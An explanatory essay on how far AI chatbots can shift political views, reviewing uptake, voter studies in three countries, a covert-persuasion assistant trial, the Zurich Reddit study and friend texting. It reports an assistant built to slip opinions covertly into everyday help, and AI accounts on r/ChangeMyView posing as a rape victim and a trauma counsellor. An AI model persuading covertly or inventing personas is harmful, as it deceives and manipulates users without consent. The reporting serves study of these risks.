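Few people may choose to talk to a chatbot, judging by the response to the $1 offer in the cost study. Of 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 102 wrote at least one message to the chatbot and 73 wrote at least two. *Science* described this trial in a news feature in August 2026, according to Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the feature.

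If only the people who talk to the chatbot are affected, the average effect on everyone who sees the offer is

average effect = share who talk × effect on those who talk

Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 (0.88%) had the conversation. If the conversation raises their support for a policy by 10 percentage points, support among everyone who saw the advertisement rises by 0.088 points. Out of 100,000 people who saw it, about 885 would talk and 88 would become supporters. If the effect then faded in the same proportion as in the first experiment, where it fell from 13 points to 5, only about 34 would remain.

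An effect that small is nearly impossible to detect. If about half the population supports a policy, a simple randomized trial would need around 5 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 0.088 points. Chatbots could therefore have a large effect on each person who talks to them without leaving visible traces in an election. But the lack of visible traces also means the effect on the election was probably small, which is Tadepalli's main practical point.

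Text messages have had a similar response rate. Santalucia told NPR that the firm had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every 100 texts. The share of people who talked may be higher, since a person can receive several texts.

Those who do talk may also be harder to persuade than survey participants. Chen and colleagues compared transcripts and found that people recruited through Meta were less persuadable or less willing to engage than people on Prolific. A university ran the advertisements, and people tend to respond more to universities than to other organisations. A political campaign might do worse, especially since people dislike AI outreach from campaigns.

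Uptake can change, however. A person who scrolls past an advertisement for a political chatbot might later ask an assistant about the candidates. If a tenth of voters did so and the conversations moved their support by 10 points, the average effect across all voters would be one point.

### Voters in three countries

Elections are a harder test than little-discussed policies because many voters have already chosen a side. In a study published in *Nature* in December 2025, Lin and co-authors had voters in the US, Canada and Poland talk to chatbots that supported one of the leading candidates.

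More than 2,000 Americans took part in a study of political chatbots before the 2024 presidential election. A chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale in about six minutes, according to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025). The effects were larger, roughly 10 points, among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, as Science News reported in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

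The largest shift came among 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics. Smithsonian magazine's *Can Chatting With an A.I. Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs?* reports a shift of 10 to 14 points, compared with about 4.5 for professional video advertisements on policy issues. People may be easier to persuade about a ballot measure they have barely considered than about a candidate they have watched for years. Scientific American also reports that people who knew less about politics were the most persuadable, and that chatbots were less persuasive when they did not use evidence.

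We can infer little from these results about who would win an election. A Trump supporter whose rating of Harris's side rises from 10 to 14 still votes for Trump, while the same rise might switch the vote of an undecided voter at 48. The outcome of an election depends on how many voters are close to the middle, which an average shift does not show.

Paid experiments also remove most of the competition a chatbot would face in a campaign. Participants gave one chatbot several minutes of attention, and no opposing campaign answered it. Outside the experiment, voters can close the window, and they hear from the other side before polling day. If both campaigns used equally good chatbots on similar voters, much of the effect could cancel out. In AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), David Rand, one of Lin's co-authors, says that getting people to engage with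 a chatbot at all is hard.

### Opinions slipped into everyday help

A company that runs a popular assistant already has users who come to it for help, so it would not have to recruit anyone. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether such an assistant could covertly change opinions. They built an assistant, gave American voters four weeks to get used to it, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to different versions for another eight weeks.

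One version of the assistant had instructions to argue against the user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It could do so only in passing, when the argument fit naturally into a conversation about work, money or a similar subject. The other groups used an ordinary assistant, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

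| | Effect on attitudes, in standard deviations | Effect on a hypothetical vote, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 | 1 |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 |

Opportunities to persuade were scarce. After five weeks, only a third of people with the persuasive assistant had seen it mention basic income. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the site, but 40% of people still never saw a mention. Only 0.74% of conversations touched on the midterm elections.

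Lack of exposure explains only part of the weak result. If the whole effect came from the 60% who saw a mention, it would average 0.034 / 0.60, or about 0.06 standard deviations per person. That is still a sixth of the effect of the open conversation, so a few passing remarks are evidently much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

Hidden persuasion worked better when people discussed the subject at length. In a separate test, Velez and colleagues paid users to talk to the assistant about social media. A version that secretly favoured social media moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations compared with a balanced version, and the effect was still 0.10 three weeks later. An assistant could therefore have more influence on subjects that people bring up themselves, such as which product to buy.

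This experiment is the best answer so far to the objection that covert persuasion might be powerful but undetected, because the researchers knew exactly who had received it. It does not rule out a small effect that matters. The estimated change in the vote was one point in the intended direction, but the true effect could be anywhere from 1.6 points in the opposite direction to 3.7 points in the intended one. A one-point change would matter more if a company with millions of users tried to produce it among all of them at once.

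The company could also try harder to persuade users, but they might notice. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok brought up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Velez and colleagues' participants were paid to have at least ten conversations a week, so they couldn't easily stop using an assistant that annoyed them.

### Invented people on Reddit

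Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on unpaid people who didn't know about the experiment. They had AI-run accounts post on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where users award a delta to an argument that changes their mind. According to Linch, the accounts used GPT-4o and ranked at the 98th percentile of users at changing minds. In an earlier OpenAI test, contractors rated GPT-4o's arguments at about the 78th percentile of human arguments.

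The accounts posed as people with relevant experience. One claimed to be a rape victim, another a trauma counsellor who specialised in abuse, and a third a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. These identities gave the accounts a credibility that an AI lacks. A reader who would ignore a chatbot's general remarks about sexual violence may listen carefully to someone who says they experienced it.

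Such a claim is also false evidence. A reader cannot check a stranger's account of an assault, and most people would think it cruel to demand proof. The users did not know they were in an experiment, so they could neither consent nor withdraw. Some may have responded to an invented victim by sharing their own experiences. The researchers abandoned the study after a backlash. Linch calls the study unethical but thinks this made it more realistic, because people who use AI to manipulate others will not follow research ethics either.

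The evidence that the accounts were unusually persuasive is weak. The researchers compared them with whoever else used the forum, instead of randomly assigning posts to AI and human writers. Tan and colleagues found that early replies win more deltas, so software could rank highly just by answering sooner. A delta also records what someone says at that moment, and the person may think differently a week later.

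The ranking also can't show how much the false identities helped. The 78th and 98th percentiles aren't directly comparable, because one is based on contractors' ratings and the other on changes of mind on a live forum. Researchers could measure the effect of a speaker's standing more safely by showing consenting volunteers the same argument with and without a personal history, after telling them that some details might be invented.

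### Texts from friends

Friends who try to persuade each other already have a relationship to draw on. Before the 2018 US midterms, the app Outvote helped people text their friends to urge them to vote, and it randomized part of the texting. *Assessing the Effects of Friend-to-Friend Texting on Turnout* (Schein, Vafa and colleagues, 2021) estimates that the texts raised turnout by 8.3 percentage points among people who received one because of the random assignment. This is among the largest effects in research on getting people to vote.

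The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of 1.2 to 15.3 points. App users did not always text the friends they were supposed to, and the researchers limited their analysis to people with more reliable data. Getting someone to vote is also different from changing whom they vote for.

The friendship probably helped partly because people tend to read messages from their friends, which avoids much of the exposure problem that chatbots face. They may also expect the friend to ask later whether they voted, and not want to say no.

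The trial cannot separate these effects from that of a simple reminder, because no strangers sent the same texts. A better experiment would randomly assign people to receive identical words from a friend, an unknown volunteer or an openly identified AI, and would record who opened the message and who voted. If more people opened the friend's text, but those who opened it were no more likely to vote than those who opened the others, friendship would mainly help by getting the message read. If those who opened the friend's text were also more likely to vote, they would be responding to something besides the words.
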